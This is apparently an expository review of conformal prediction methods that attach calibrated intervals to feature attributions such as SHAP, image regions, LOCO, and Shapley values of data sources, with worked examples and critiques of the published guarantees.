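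Lou and colleagues report that GeoXCP "provided reliable explanations" in simulations and on real data. High coverage of a model's own SHAP values would support this only for the fitted model. Testing whether the explanations are also reliable for the process that generated the data would require comparing the intervals with attributions computed from the formula used in the simulations. A good result would still depend on how well the model had learned that formula, which the calibration does not measure.

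Luo and Lou call the intervals "confidence intervals" in the text but use "prediction interval" in a figure caption. "Prediction interval" fits better because each interval is for a single new case's value, which anyone with the model can compute.

The usage example also contains a mistake. It sets aside 20% of the data for calibration and testing, but then takes the calibration and test inputs from the full data set and the coordinates from the 20%. The lengths don't match, so the code would stop with an error. A user who fixed this by supplying all the coordinates would calibrate mostly on training cases, where the errors can be misleadingly small.

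### Keeping enough of an image

An image can have tens of thousands of pixels, so exact SHAP values for a calibration set may take too much computation. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, instead look for a part of the image that is enough for the model to give the same label as it gives the whole image. They can check this by running the model on that part with the rest blanked out, which requires neither a correct explanation nor a correct label.

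An explanation method first gives every pixel an attribution. For calibration image $x_i$, the conformity score is the highest cutoff that preserves the label:

$$\sigma_i = \max\big\{\tau : h\big(x_i \text{ with only the pixels where } \phi \ge \tau\big) = h(x_i)\big\},$$

where $h$ is the label that the model returns. A high $\sigma_i$ means that a few top-scoring pixels are enough. The method then picks one cutoff for all new images, low enough that about 95% of the calibration images have a $\sigma_i$ at least as high, and keeps the pixels that score above it.

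The published formula sets this cutoff slightly too high. With 19 calibration images and a 90% target, it picks the 17th highest score, but by the rank argument it should pick the 18th. A new image's score then reaches the cutoff only 85% of the time. With $n$ calibration images, the shortfall is at most $1/(n+1)$, which is negligible for a thousand images.

Single pixels tend to give a scattered, noisy selection, so Alkhatib and Lowry tried four versions of the score:

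| Version | What it does |
|---|---|
| Pixelwise | Keeps each pixel that scores above the cutoff |
| Super-pixels | Keeps a patch of similar neighbouring pixels if enough of them score above the cutoff |
| Scaled values | Does the same after standardizing the attributions within each image |
| Summed values | Adds pixels from the highest attribution down until their total reaches a calibrated limit |

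Scaling matters because the same cutoff applies to every image. If the attributions in one image are ten times as large as in another, a cutoff chosen for the first would remove nearly everything from the second.

The experiments used ResNet50 networks as the models explained and six image data sets, including Imagenette and Animal-10. The attributions came from five methods. Saliency and InputXGradient use the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel. KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and FastSHAP approximate Shapley values, and FastSHAP uses a network trained to do this.

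Alkhatib and Lowry measured the size of the kept region and its fidelity, which is how often the region reproduces the original label. FastSHAP generally needed the smallest regions and KernelSHAP much larger ones. For one picture of an English springer spaniel, the FastSHAP and GradientSHAP regions both preserved the label at 95% confidence, but the FastSHAP region was smaller. The two versions of the score that use patches gave smaller regions at high confidence levels than the two that use single pixels. Of the four versions, summed values gave the largest regions.

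For a given version of the score, fidelity was similar across all five explanation methods, as it should be after calibration. Random attributions would also reach the target, but only by keeping most of the image. The size of the region is therefore a better measure of an explanation method's quality than fidelity.

Fidelity was closer to the chosen confidence level with patches than with single pixels. Sampling variation should affect both about equally, so there may be another cause. Adding pixels to an explanation can change the label, and the method assumes that it doesn't. An image's score is the highest cutoff that preserves its label, but the method applies a lower cutoff to most images, which keeps more pixels. Suppose a picture shows a spaniel on a sofa. The head alone gives "spaniel", the head with part of the sofa gives "sofa", and the whole picture gives "spaniel" again. If the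 calibrated cutoff keeps the head and part of the sofa, the label changes even though the image's score was high enough.

The rank argument guarantees only that the kept region contains a smaller region that would preserve the label. Alkhatib and Lowry state that the kept region is itself sufficient with the chosen probability, which would require that adding pixels to a region that preserves the label never changes the label. A stricter score would fix this. If $\sigma_i$ were the highest cutoff at which the label is preserved both there and at every lower cutoff, then any image with a high enough score would keep its label, though the regions would be somewhat larger.

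A region that preserves the label is not necessarily the reason for it. The spaniel's head or its body might each be enough on its own. The label can also stay the same while the model's confidence in it falls from 90% to 40%. The method also treats right and wrong labels alike, so for the picture that the network in the first section mistook for a typewriter keyboard, a region that still gives "typewriter keyboard" would count as a success.

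Blanking out pixels creates unusual inputs too. Alkhatib and Lowry replace them with a fixed baseline value, so the model receives an image of a few patches on a plain background, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The outline of the patches could itself lead the model to predict "dog". These problems affect what a preserved label means, but not the coverage, because the calibration images are blanked out in the same way as the new ones.

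The user can also test the region for a new image by running the model on it once. If the label has changed, lowering the cutoff step by step will eventually restore it, since keeping every pixel gives the original image. A few dozen runs would therefore give certainty for that image instead of a 95% guarantee. The calibrated cutoff avoids those runs, which matters if there are millions of images to explain. It also lets the user compare explanation methods by the size of the regions they need at the same confidence level.

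## Can it bound the distance to the true explanation?

A bank never observes the true explanation of the process that generated its data, so it cannot use real data to calibrate an interval for that explanation. In *But Are You Sure?* (2023), Charlie Marx and colleagues therefore simulate markets in which the true explanation is known, since they aim to learn about the world rather than audit a model.

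### Simulated data with known explanations

The method requires a prior, a probability distribution over the relations that might hold between the features and the outcome. For a linear relation, this could be a normal distribution for each coefficient. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Train a model $\hat f$ on the real data and compute its explanation $\phi(\hat f)$.
2. Draw a relation $f_t$ from the prior and treat it as the truth.
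3. Keep the real features, but replace the real outcomes with outcomes generated from $f_t$, including noise.
4. Train a new model $\hat f_t$ on these data, using the same procedure as for the original.
5. Record the distance between the known explanation and the recovered one, $s_t = \|\phi(f_t)-\phi(\hat f_t)\|$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $T$ distances. Take the $k$-th smallest, with $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(T+1)\rceil$, and report every explanation within that distance of $\phi(\hat f)$.

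With 100 repetitions and a 95% target, $k$ is 96. Suppose the bank's model attributes 0.9 million kroner to size on average, and the 96th smallest distance is 0.3 million. The interval then runs from 0.6 to 1.2 million.

The rank argument applies to whole data sets instead of single flats. If the real relation is one more draw from the prior, and the real outcomes arose from it as the simulated ones did, the distance for the real data is equally likely to take any of the $T+1$ ranks. Therefore

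$$P\big(\phi(f)\in C\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The distances include the effects of noise, limited data and regularization. Because the true explanation is known in each simulation, they also capture bias that all the refits share. Bands based on refitting miss this bias.

### An average over the prior

The probability in this guarantee is an average over all the relations in the prior and all the data they could produce. The bank's market has only one relation, and coverage for that relation can be much lower.

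Suppose the explanation is a single slope, and the prior for it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The raw estimate has a standard error of 0.5, and the training procedure shrinks it by 20% to reduce noise. With many simulations, the 95% margin is 0.88. If the true slope is 0, the interval contains it 97% of the time. If the true slope is 3, shrinkage makes the estimate too low by 0.6 on average, and coverage is 76%. Slopes that large are rare under the prior, so they hardly affect average coverage.

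The guarantee also does little to ensure that the interval is informative. Marx and colleagues point out that an interval can satisfy it without using the data. In this example, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 does so because it contains 95% of the slopes in the prior. The conformal interval is less than half as wide because it is centred on an estimate from the data. However, its width depends only on the prior, the real features and the training procedure, so the real outcomes don't affect it, even if they leave much more doubt about the slope than the simulated outcomes typically do.

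Scientists use the same approach to estimate the parameters of simulators, such as an infection rate in a model of an epidemic. *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2023) uses it to calibrate neural networks that approximate a posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) note in *CP4SBI* that coverage averaged over data sets is less informative than coverage for the observation at hand. One of their remedies uses a regression tree to group similar simulated data sets, then calibrates separately in each group.

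A bank could group its simulated markets in the same way, but it would need at least 19 markets in each group for a finite 95% interval. This requirement is harder to meet for explanations than for simulators, because the bank has to train a new model for every simulated market, while Patel and colleagues' network gives a posterior for any new data set without retraining.

### Frequentist and Bayesian rivals

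Marx and colleagues also propose two methods that don't calibrate on simulated explanations. The frequentist one requires no prior. It collects every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and reports the range of their explanations. To decide what counts as "nearly", it uses a bound $\epsilon$ on the difference between any model's average loss in the data, $L_n$, and its average loss in the population, $L$. If the bound holds for all models in the class, the true model $f^*$ satisfies

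$$L_n(f^*) \le L(f^*)+\epsilon \le L(\hat f)+\epsilon \le L_n(\hat f)+2\epsilon,$$

where $\hat f$ is the model that fits the data best. The middle step holds because no model has a lower population loss than the true one. The collection of models within $2\epsilon$ of the best therefore includes the true model whenever the bound holds, and the range of explanations includes the true explanation.

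This guarantee applies to every true relation in the class, but it is hard to use. The bounds are loose, and they require a fairly simple class of models. Finding the most extreme explanation among the qualifying models is also a difficult optimization problem. Marx and colleagues solve it approximately by training models on a mixture of the loss and the explanation's value. If the search misses the extremes, the reported interval is too narrow.

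A smaller tolerance narrows the range, but the guarantee no longer holds. The collection of good models also depends on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) resampled one data set 500 times and found that the range of a feature's importance across the good models was unstable.

The Bayesian method draws many relations from the posterior, explains each one, and reports the middle 95% of the explanations. Its guarantee is conditional on the observed data, so it is stronger than the conformal one. Both methods require the right prior, but the Bayesian method also requires exact draws from the posterior, which take too much computation for many models, including neural networks. Marx and colleagues recommend the conformal method for those models.

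### Two nearly identical features

Marx and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They drew the coefficients of 100 true linear relations from a standard normal prior and generated 100 cases from each relation. The explanation was the average absolute Shapley value of each feature. For a linear model, this is proportional to the absolute value of the feature's coefficient, so the task was to recover the sizes of three coefficients. The naive method refits the model many times and uses the spread of the explanations. The target coverage was 95%.

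| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50.7% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The naive intervals fail because every refitted model has the same bias. The data determine the sum of the first two coefficients precisely but contain little information about how to divide it between them. Ridge regression, which Marx and colleagues used here, favours an even division. If the true coefficients are 1 and 0, a ridge penalty that matches the prior gives about 0.75 and 0.25 on average.

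The Bayesian and conformal results are too close to tell apart. Each coverage figure comes from 300 checks (three features for each of 100 relations), so its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points even if the checks are independent.

Marx and colleagues then drew the true coefficients from a normal distribution with mean 1, while both methods still assumed a mean of 0. The Bayesian method's coverage fell to 75.1%, while the conformal method's was 98.7%. When the true coefficients instead had half the assumed variance, coverage was 96.0% for the Bayesian method and 98.0% for the conformal one.

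Both tests were too mild to show that the conformal method is robust to a wrong prior. Raising every coefficient by the same amount changes the sum of the first two, which the data determine well, but leaves their difference centred on 0, as the prior assumes. Halving the variance makes the true values less extreme than the prior assumes, so they are easier to cover.

A harder test would centre the first two coefficients on 3 and −3. The same ridge regression would estimate them at about 1.5 and −1.5 on average. The conformal margin for each coefficient would still be about 1, because it comes from simulations under the assumed prior. Coverage for these two coefficients would be only about 15%.

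The drop in the Bayesian method's coverage is also puzzling. With 100 cases, the data outweigh the prior's mean for everything except the difference between the first two coefficients, and the prior's mean for that difference was correct. An exact posterior should therefore have kept coverage close to 95%. Marx and colleagues report the drop without explaining it, so the 75% is weak evidence about how the two methods compare when the prior is wrong.

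### Digits, cars and wine

Marx and colleagues trained neural networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 images of handwritten digits and explained the networks with Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for such models. The conformal intervals for the pixels' attributions narrowed quickly as the training set grew, and the uncertainty was negligible with 10,000 images.

The prior here was a normal distribution over the network's weights, centred either on zero or on the weights of a network partly trained on other digits. It is hard to say whether either version is realistic. A network with random weights doesn't sort images into digits as people do, so its explanation may be easier or harder to recover than the true one. Marx and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the chosen prior.

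They also computed the average absolute Shapley values of features in eight real data sets, using networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight were important, with little uncertainty, in the data on cars' fuel consumption. Many intervals overlapped in the wine data, and the intervals in the protein data supported no meaningful ranking of the features. These results show that the method can produce informative intervals, but their coverage cannot be checked because nobody knows the true explanations.

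### A hundred retrained models

Each calibration point in this method requires retraining the model, not only running the finished one. A hundred points require 100 training runs and 200 explanations, one for each simulated relation and one for each recovered model. If each training run takes an hour, calibration takes about four days on one machine, although the runs can be done in parallel.

With the minimum of 19 simulated data sets, the coverage of 95% intervals varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. With 100 data sets, the standard deviation is 2.1 points. The hospital that bought its model can't use the method unless the seller agrees to retrain the model. A bank that can retrain its own model may find the amount of retraining acceptable for one important explanation, but it must repeat the process whenever it changes the features, the size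 of the data set or the training procedure.

### Average SHAP size without a prior

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, by Justin Whitehouse, Ayush Sawarni and Vasilis Syrgkanis (2026), avoids the prior by aiming at a single number. Let $\phi_j(x)$ be the SHAP value of feature $j$ at input $x$, computed from the true average outcome $f^*$ instead of a fitted model. The target is

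$$\theta_p = \mathbb{E}\,|\phi_j(X)|^p.$$

With $p=1$, this is the average absolute SHAP value, which software often plots as a feature's importance. With $p=2$, it is the average squared SHAP value. The unknown features vary independently of the known ones, as in common software.

The obvious estimate replaces $\phi_j$ with a learned version $\hat\phi$ and averages over the cases. But errors in $\hat\phi$ pass straight into the result. If a case's true SHAP value is 2 and the estimate is 2.1, its square is 4.41 instead of 4. Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections. For $p=2$ and two independent cases, $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$, the corrected quantity is

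$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + 2\hat\phi(X)\big\{\psi(X,X')-\hat\phi(X)\big\} + \hat\alpha(X')\big\{Y'-\hat f(X')\big\}.$$

Here $\psi(X,X')$ is the Shapley value computed from the fitted model $\hat f$, with the values of the unknown features taken from $X'$. If $\hat f$ is right, $\psi$ averages 2 in the example, so the first correction is $2\times2.1\times(2-2.1)=-0.42$, which changes 4.41 to 3.99. The size of the error falls from 0.41 to 0.01, which is the square of the original error, $2.1-2=0.1$.

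The second correction uses real outcomes to remove the main effect of errors in $\hat f$. Its weight $\hat\alpha$ is large for combinations of features that are rare in the data but common when the features vary independently. The final estimate averages the corrected quantity over all pairs of cases, and the interval extends the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side.

The case $p=1$ is harder because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$. With $\beta=10$, this leaves a SHAP value of 0.5 almost unchanged but turns 0.05 into 0.023. As the sample size $n$ grows, $\beta$ has to increase fast enough for the smoothing error to disappear, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

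They prove that coverage approaches the target as the sample grows, under several conditions:

- The outcome is bounded.
- The learned quantities come from separate data and improve fast enough. For $p=2$, the error in $\hat\phi$ must eventually more than halve when the sample becomes 16 times as large. The uncorrected estimate would need the error to fall to less than a quarter. For $p=1$, the condition is stricter than for $p=2$.
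- The features are not too strongly dependent, so that the weights in the second correction stay under control.
- For $p=1$, the SHAP values don't cluster too tightly around zero, although they may be exactly zero for some cases.

The condition on dependence is strict, requiring two jointly normal features to have a correlation below 0.5 in absolute value. This excludes the test with a correlation of 0.99, which the Bayesian and conformal methods passed with the right prior. The standard result also fails if a feature has no effect, because the estimated standard error then shrinks too fast. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the standard error, which makes the interval conservative for weak features.

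Whitehouse and colleagues ran simulations to measure how accurately neural networks learned the SHAP values of one feature out of five. With a corrected training objective and all the data used for both learning stages, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 with 500 cases to 0.141 with 20,000. With an uncorrected objective and the data split between the stages, it fell from 1.745 to 0.288. Because the two setups differ in both the objective and the use of data, these figures don't isolate the effect of the correction, but the researchers report that it consistently helped. Better estimates should make the intervals more reliable, but the simulations didn't test how often the intervals contain the true average in samples of this size.

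*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) tested the coverage of a related method, which measures how much each feature contributes to the variation in a given model's predictions and accounts for correlation between features. With 500 cases and independent features, the 95% intervals had 91% to 96% coverage. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for them fell to 73% and 68%.

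In a separate run with the same correlation, more data made the problem worse. Coverage for one of the two features fell from 76% with 500 cases to 46% with 2,000. The estimated standard error almost halved, but the actual variation between samples barely changed. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance value for a group of strongly correlated features. The prediction function was known in these simulations, so even good coverage would not have shown that the method can recover the true relation behind a fitted model.

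### What each method has to assume

All four methods can aim at the explanation of the data-generating process, but they replace the missing answers with different assumptions:

| Method | Main assumptions | Coverage guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | The true relation belongs to a model class with a known error bound | At least the target for every relation in the class |
| Bayesian | The prior and noise model are right, and exact posterior draws are available | At least the target, given the observed data |
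| Conformal | The prior and noise model are right, and the model can be retrained | At least the target, averaged over the prior and the data |
| Semi-parametric | The outcome is bounded, dependence is limited, and the learned quantities improve fast enough | Approaches the target as the sample grows |

An analyst can check the assumed correlations between features against the data, but a prior is harder to check. If data simulated from the prior look nothing like the real data, it is probably wrong, but realistic simulations don't show that it is right. In the harder test above, for example, the coefficients are centred on 3 and −3, but the two features are so similar that their effects largely cancel, and the outcomes would look much like those from a relation with small coefficients.

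The true explanation also depends on which features the dataset includes. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from credit data. The share of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance appeared important for predicting default when it was the only feature, but the interval for its importance included zero once the data had other features too.

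Their method extends the frequentist approach to features missing from the data by widening the collection of good models to include every relation that could hold among the recorded features once the missing ones are fixed. The user has to supply an upper limit on how badly any of those relations would predict the recorded data, and the method adds an allowance for the limited sample. With 10,000 cases and a million candidate models for predicting default or repayment, this allowance is 2.9 percentage points of error at 95% confidence. More data reduce the allowance, but the limit for the missing features remains a judgement, and the guarantee fails if the user sets it too low.

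## Can it predict how much a feature will help on the next case?

A bank can usually value a flat more accurately if it knows the flat's size, but not always. If a large flat sells cheaply because only one bidder turned up, a valuation that ignored its size may come closer to the price. How much a feature helps on one flat therefore depends on the sale price, so the bank can calculate it for every calibration flat, because those have sold, but not for a new flat until it sells.

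This makes a feature's contribution to accuracy a natural target for conformal prediction. Like a sale price, it is unknown when the prediction is made but can be calculated later. In contrast, anyone with the model can compute a SHAP value immediately, and nobody ever observes the true explanation of the market.

### Dropping one feature

Lei and colleagues proposed a simple measure of this contribution, called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature). They train the model twice on the same cases, once with all the features and once without feature $j$. The benefit of the feature is the rise in absolute error when it is dropped:

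$$\Delta_j(X,Y) = |Y-\hat f_{-j}(X)| - |Y-\hat f(X)|.$$

Suppose the full model predicts that a flat will sell for 7 million kroner, and the model without size predicts 5 million. If the flat sells for 7.2 million, the errors are 0.2 and 2.2 million, so including size reduced the error by 2 million. If it sells for 5.5 million, the errors are 1.5 and 0.5 million, so including size increased the error by 1 million.

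Before the sale, the bank has only a conformal interval $C(x)$ for the price. It can work out the benefit for every price in that interval:

$$W_j(x) = \big\{\,|y-\hat f_{-j}(x)| - |y-\hat f(x)| : y \in C(x)\,\big\}.$$

If the price interval runs from 4 to 10 million, the benefit could be anywhere from −2 to 2 million. The bank learns nothing from this, because the two predictions are 2 million apart and the benefit can never exceed that gap in either direction. If the price interval runs from 6.5 to 7.5 million, the benefit is between 1 and 2 million, so the bank can expect the size to help.

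Whenever the price falls inside its interval, the benefit of every feature falls inside its own set. For a model with $M$ features, therefore,

$$P\big(\Delta_1 \in W_1,\; \ldots,\; \Delta_M \in W_M\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee needs no correction for the number of features, unlike the separate intervals for imitated SHAP values. It still holds if the bank looks at the results before deciding which feature to report.

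The argument also works for any pair of models. A hospital that cannot retrain its purchased model could use its own older model in place of $\hat f_{-j}$ and predict how much the purchased model will improve on the older one for the next patient. But the full model needs the feature's value to make its prediction, so a doctor can't use a LOCO interval to decide whether a test is worth ordering for a patient who hasn't had it.

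### When the interval excludes zero

Let $D$ be the gap between the two predictions. With an ordinary split conformal margin $\hat q$, the set of possible benefits is

$$W_j(x) = \big[\max(-D,\; D-2\hat q),\; D\big].$$

The interval for the feature's benefit lies above zero only if $D$ is larger than $2\hat q$, the full width of the price interval. With the earlier margin of 620,000 kroner, dropping the feature would have to change the valuation by more than 1.24 million. The upper end of the benefit interval is never negative, so the interval can't show that a feature will make a prediction worse.

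For a single feature, the benefit interval is also wider than its stated coverage requires. In the example with prices from 6.5 to 7.5 million, a sale at 9 million would fall outside the price interval, but the benefit would still be 2 million. Only prices below 6.5 million give a benefit outside the benefit interval. If prices fall above and below the price interval equally often, a 90% price interval gives about 95% coverage for the benefit.

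Lei and colleagues illustrated the method on 1,000 simulated cases with six features, three of which had no effect. The true relation was a sum of three curves, one for each relevant feature, and each curve stayed between −1 and 1. They report that many 90% intervals for the relevant features lay above zero where those curves were far from zero. The intervals for the other features all contained zero.

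The stated noise level doesn't fit this result. With a standard deviation of 1, a 90% interval for the outcome must be about 3.3 wide, and dropping one curve should change the prediction by about 1 at most, so hardly any interval should exclude zero. The standard deviation would have to be below about 0.3 for the larger effects to show up, so the published description of the simulation may contain an error.

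### The next flat and the average flat

More data will not shrink these intervals to zero, because they describe variation between cases, which remains however good the models are. Suppose the bank has enough sales data to make both models as good as they can be, and they value this kind of flat at 7 million with the size and 5 million without it. Suppose also that prices are normally distributed around 7 million with a standard deviation of 1 million. Knowing the size then worsens the valuation when the price is below 6 million, which happens 16% of the time, and improves it the other 84%. The 90% price interval is 5.36 to 8.64 million, so the interval for the benefit runs from −1.29 to 2 million.

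The average benefit for flats of this kind is 1.22 million, and a 95% confidence interval for that average would extend about 0.22 million either side with 100 sales and 0.02 million with 10,000. A bank needs this average to decide whether to collect a feature for all its valuations, but it needs the wider interval to predict the feature's benefit for one particular valuation.

Lei and colleagues provide intervals for the average too. They compute $\Delta_j$ on $m$ held-out cases and report

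$$\bar\Delta_j \pm z_{\alpha/2}\,\frac{s_j}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar\Delta_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benefits and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for 95% coverage. This interval relies on a large-sample approximation. For the median benefit, they use rank-based tests that also work in small samples.

In a test of the median version on 200 simulated cases, only five of the 500 features mattered. A lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, selected 17 features on half of the data, including the five relevant ones. On the other half, the intervals for those five were well above zero, and the intervals for the other 12 were close to it. Each interval had a stricter target to allow for the 17 comparisons, a correction that the average and median need but the sets $W_j$ do not.

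The average still depends on which two models were trained. In the journal version of the paper, Lei and colleagues note that computing time restricts the method to split conformal prediction, so the results apply to the models fitted on one half of the data. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) instead defines LOCO for the data-generating process. It replaces the two fitted models with the true average outcome given all the features and the true average given all but one, then takes the expected rise in loss from leaving that feature out. An interval for that quantity must also allow for errors in estimating the two averages.

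### Which features make a prediction uncertain

In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023), David Watson and colleagues attribute a prediction's uncertainty to the features. In their example, an outcome has mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$, and both features vary evenly between 0 and 1. Ordinary SHAP values attribute the whole prediction to $X$ and none of it to $Z$, although $Z$ determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

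Watson and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, the average of $-\log p(Y)$ over the possible outcomes. For normal noise, doubling the standard deviation adds one bit of entropy. In their experiments, the value of a set of features $S$ is the expected entropy once those features are known:

$$v(S,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y\mid X)\,\big|\,X_S = x_S\big].$$

The Shapley values then add up to the entropy at $x$ minus the average entropy. In the example, the outcome has 1.44 bits more entropy than average at $Z=1$, and the Shapley values attribute the whole difference to $Z$.

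An older method, LossSHAP, attributes the model's loss on each case to the features, so it requires the outcome. Watson and colleagues average over possible outcomes instead, so a user can compute the attribution for a new case directly. This is useful when outcomes arrive late, as when an advertisement shown today leads to a purchase next week. The conformal interval is used to describe how a feature's attributions are spread over cases, not to obtain the attribution for a new one.

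To get it, Watson and colleagues compute the attributions $\phi_j$ of $m$ calibration cases, sort them, and take the values at two ranks:

$$\ell_{\text{lo}} = \lceil (m+1)\,\alpha/2 \rceil, \qquad \ell_{\text{hi}} = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha/2) \rceil.$$

The paper states that a new case's attribution lies between these values with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For this to hold, the lower rank should be rounded down, not up. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the published formula gives ranks 6 and 96, so coverage is 90/101, or 89.1%. The shortfall is negligible for large calibration sets. The interval for a feature is the same for every case, so the guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average across cases.

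Watson and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten features. The first five determined the amount of noise and the last five determined the average outcome. They trained one set of boosted trees to predict the outcome and another to predict the size of the errors, then applied TreeSHAP to both. Over 50 repetitions, coverage was between 89.5% and 90.4% for every feature and both models. These are the widths of the 90% intervals:

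| Model explained | Five relevant features | Five irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 3.6 to 8.7 | 0.16 to 0.27 |
| Amount of noise | 0.53 to 1.50 | 0.10 to 0.18 |

The two groups differ clearly in interval width, but all 20 intervals contain zero, so checking for zero can't tell the groups apart. SHAP values tend to average near zero even for an important feature, because it raises some predictions and lowers others. A useful test is therefore whether the whole interval lies within a range the user considers negligible.

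The feature may still matter even then, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a roof terrace adds 1 million kroner to a valuation, and 2% of flats have one. The SHAP value is −20,000 kroner for flats without a terrace and 980,000 for flats with one. With a large calibration set, the 90% interval would contain only −20,000. A bank that dropped the feature would undervalue every flat with a terrace.

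### Sharing out the gain in accuracy

LOCO can understate the benefit of features that overlap. Suppose a bank has two sources of information on a flat, the official records and an estate agent's description, and both contain the same facts. Its valuation is off by 0.7 million kroner without either source, and by 0.1 million with one or both. Dropping only one source doesn't change the error, so LOCO gives each a benefit of zero. Shapley values would divide the 0.6 million improvement equally between them.

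*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), by Mathew Chandy and colleagues, takes this approach for whole data sources (modalities). The value of a set of sources $S$ on case $i$ is the reduction in loss compared with a prediction that uses none:

$$v_i(S) = \ell(y_i, \hat f_\emptyset) - \ell\big(y_i, \hat f_S(x_{i,S})\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ is the squared error for numbers and, for labels, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. The Shapley formula then divides the total reduction in loss among the sources. A source can have a negative value on a case where it made the prediction worse.

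Chandy and colleagues train a separate model $\hat f_S$ for every possible set of sources. This avoids the artificial inputs that arise when software fills in the missing features of a single model, but $p$ sources require $2^p$ models, including the baseline:

| Data | Sources | Models | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10 | 1,024 | Linear regression |
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 512 | Small neural network |
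| Alzheimer's patients | 3 | 8 | Boosted trees |

LOCO would need only 11 models for the ten simulated sources. If each model took an hour to train, LOCO would take 11 hours on one machine and the Shapley method about six weeks. With twenty sources, the Shapley method would need more than a million models. To keep the digit experiment manageable, Chandy and colleagues trained each network on a single pass through the data, so the experiment's Shapley values are for briefly trained networks. The researchers suggest approximations for larger numbers of sources.

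### How far the conditional guarantee reaches

To get an interval for the new case that depends on its input $x$, Chandy and colleagues fit a lower and an upper quantile of the calibration cases' Shapley values as functions of $x$. They adapt Gibbs and colleagues' method for conditional guarantees. If the user wants to select at most $q$ sources, the quantile levels are $\alpha/(2q)$ and $1-\alpha/(2q)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, these are 5% and 95% for $q = 1$, and 1% and 99% for $q = 5$.

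The fitted functions have a linear part and a flexible part that gives similar inputs similar quantiles. A function this flexible could pass through every calibration value, so the fit includes a penalty on large coefficients.

The theorem by Chandy and colleagues guarantees coverage averaged over cases, weighted by any non-negative function of the same form as the fitted quantiles, minus a loss caused by the penalty. They describe this guarantee as conditional on the observed features, but it is weaker than that suggests because it doesn't ensure coverage at each single input, which is impossible without further assumptions.

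The loss can be substantial. In the simplest version, the fitted quantiles are two constants, $L$ and $U$, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the square of each. Setting the derivative of the penalized loss to zero gives, for large samples,

$$P\big(L \le \phi_j \le U\big) = 1-\alpha-2\lambda\,(U-L).$$

The penalty pulls both ends of the interval towards zero and makes it too narrow. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value that Chandy and colleagues used for the digits, an interval of width 3 has 84% coverage instead of 90%. For a fixed $\lambda$, the loss also depends on the units in which the user measures the improvement.

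Gibbs and colleagues partly avoid this problem by penalizing only the flexible part. If the linear part includes a constant and a list of groups, coverage stays at or above the target overall and in those groups. They also show how to estimate the loss of coverage for other weightings, and in a simulation the estimates closely matched the observed coverage. Chandy and colleagues penalize both parts, so coverage can fall below the target even in the groups.

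The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from estimating the model. Chandy and colleagues write that they account for it, but all the calibration values come from models trained once on the same data. The target is therefore how much each source will help these particular models on the next case.

### Choosing sources for each case

To choose sources for each new case, the method ranks them by the upper end of their intervals and keeps up to $q$ whose upper end is positive. This rule favours sources whose effects vary. A source that always reduces the loss by 1 would rank below one whose reduction ranges from −5 to 3, even if the second increases the loss on average.

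Chandy and colleagues prove that the chosen set is nearly as good as the best set of the same maximum size, but the allowed difference can be too large for the guarantee to be informative. For the digits, a prediction that uses no part of the image has a cross-entropy of about 2.3, so no set of sources can improve on it by more than that. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a standard kernel (the function that measures similarity between inputs), the allowed difference is about 30 for each source in the best set. The theorem also assumes that the sources are nearly independent or, for regression, that the relation is linear and the transformed features are normally distributed. The evidence for the rule therefore has to come from the experiments.

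In the simulation, the ten sources had three features each, with 250 cases for training, 250 for calibration and 500 for testing. The error fell almost steadily as the method could use more sources, and was near its minimum well before the method used all ten.

For the digits, each of the nine sources was one patch of the image. The central patch was the most useful on average, and the method chose it most often when limited to one patch, though it chose other patches for some images. Chandy and colleagues report strong accuracy with a single patch. The method looks at the whole image to decide which patch to use, so this result doesn't mean that a ninth of the image is enough to recognize a digit.

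The Alzheimer's data are closer to a real decision. The three sources were brain measurements of two proteins, amyloid-β and tau, and cortical thickness from MRI scans. The models used these to predict a memory and cognition score. Of the 557 people in the data, 175 were used for training, 175 for calibration and the rest for testing. The intervals depended on age, sex, education, diagnosis and a genetic risk factor, which a doctor can know before ordering a scan. Accuracy improved quickly up to two sources, but a third added little or made it slightly worse.

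None of these experiments reports how often the intervals contained the Shapley values or how wide the intervals were. Chandy and colleagues could have measured this on the test cases, because they had the outcomes.

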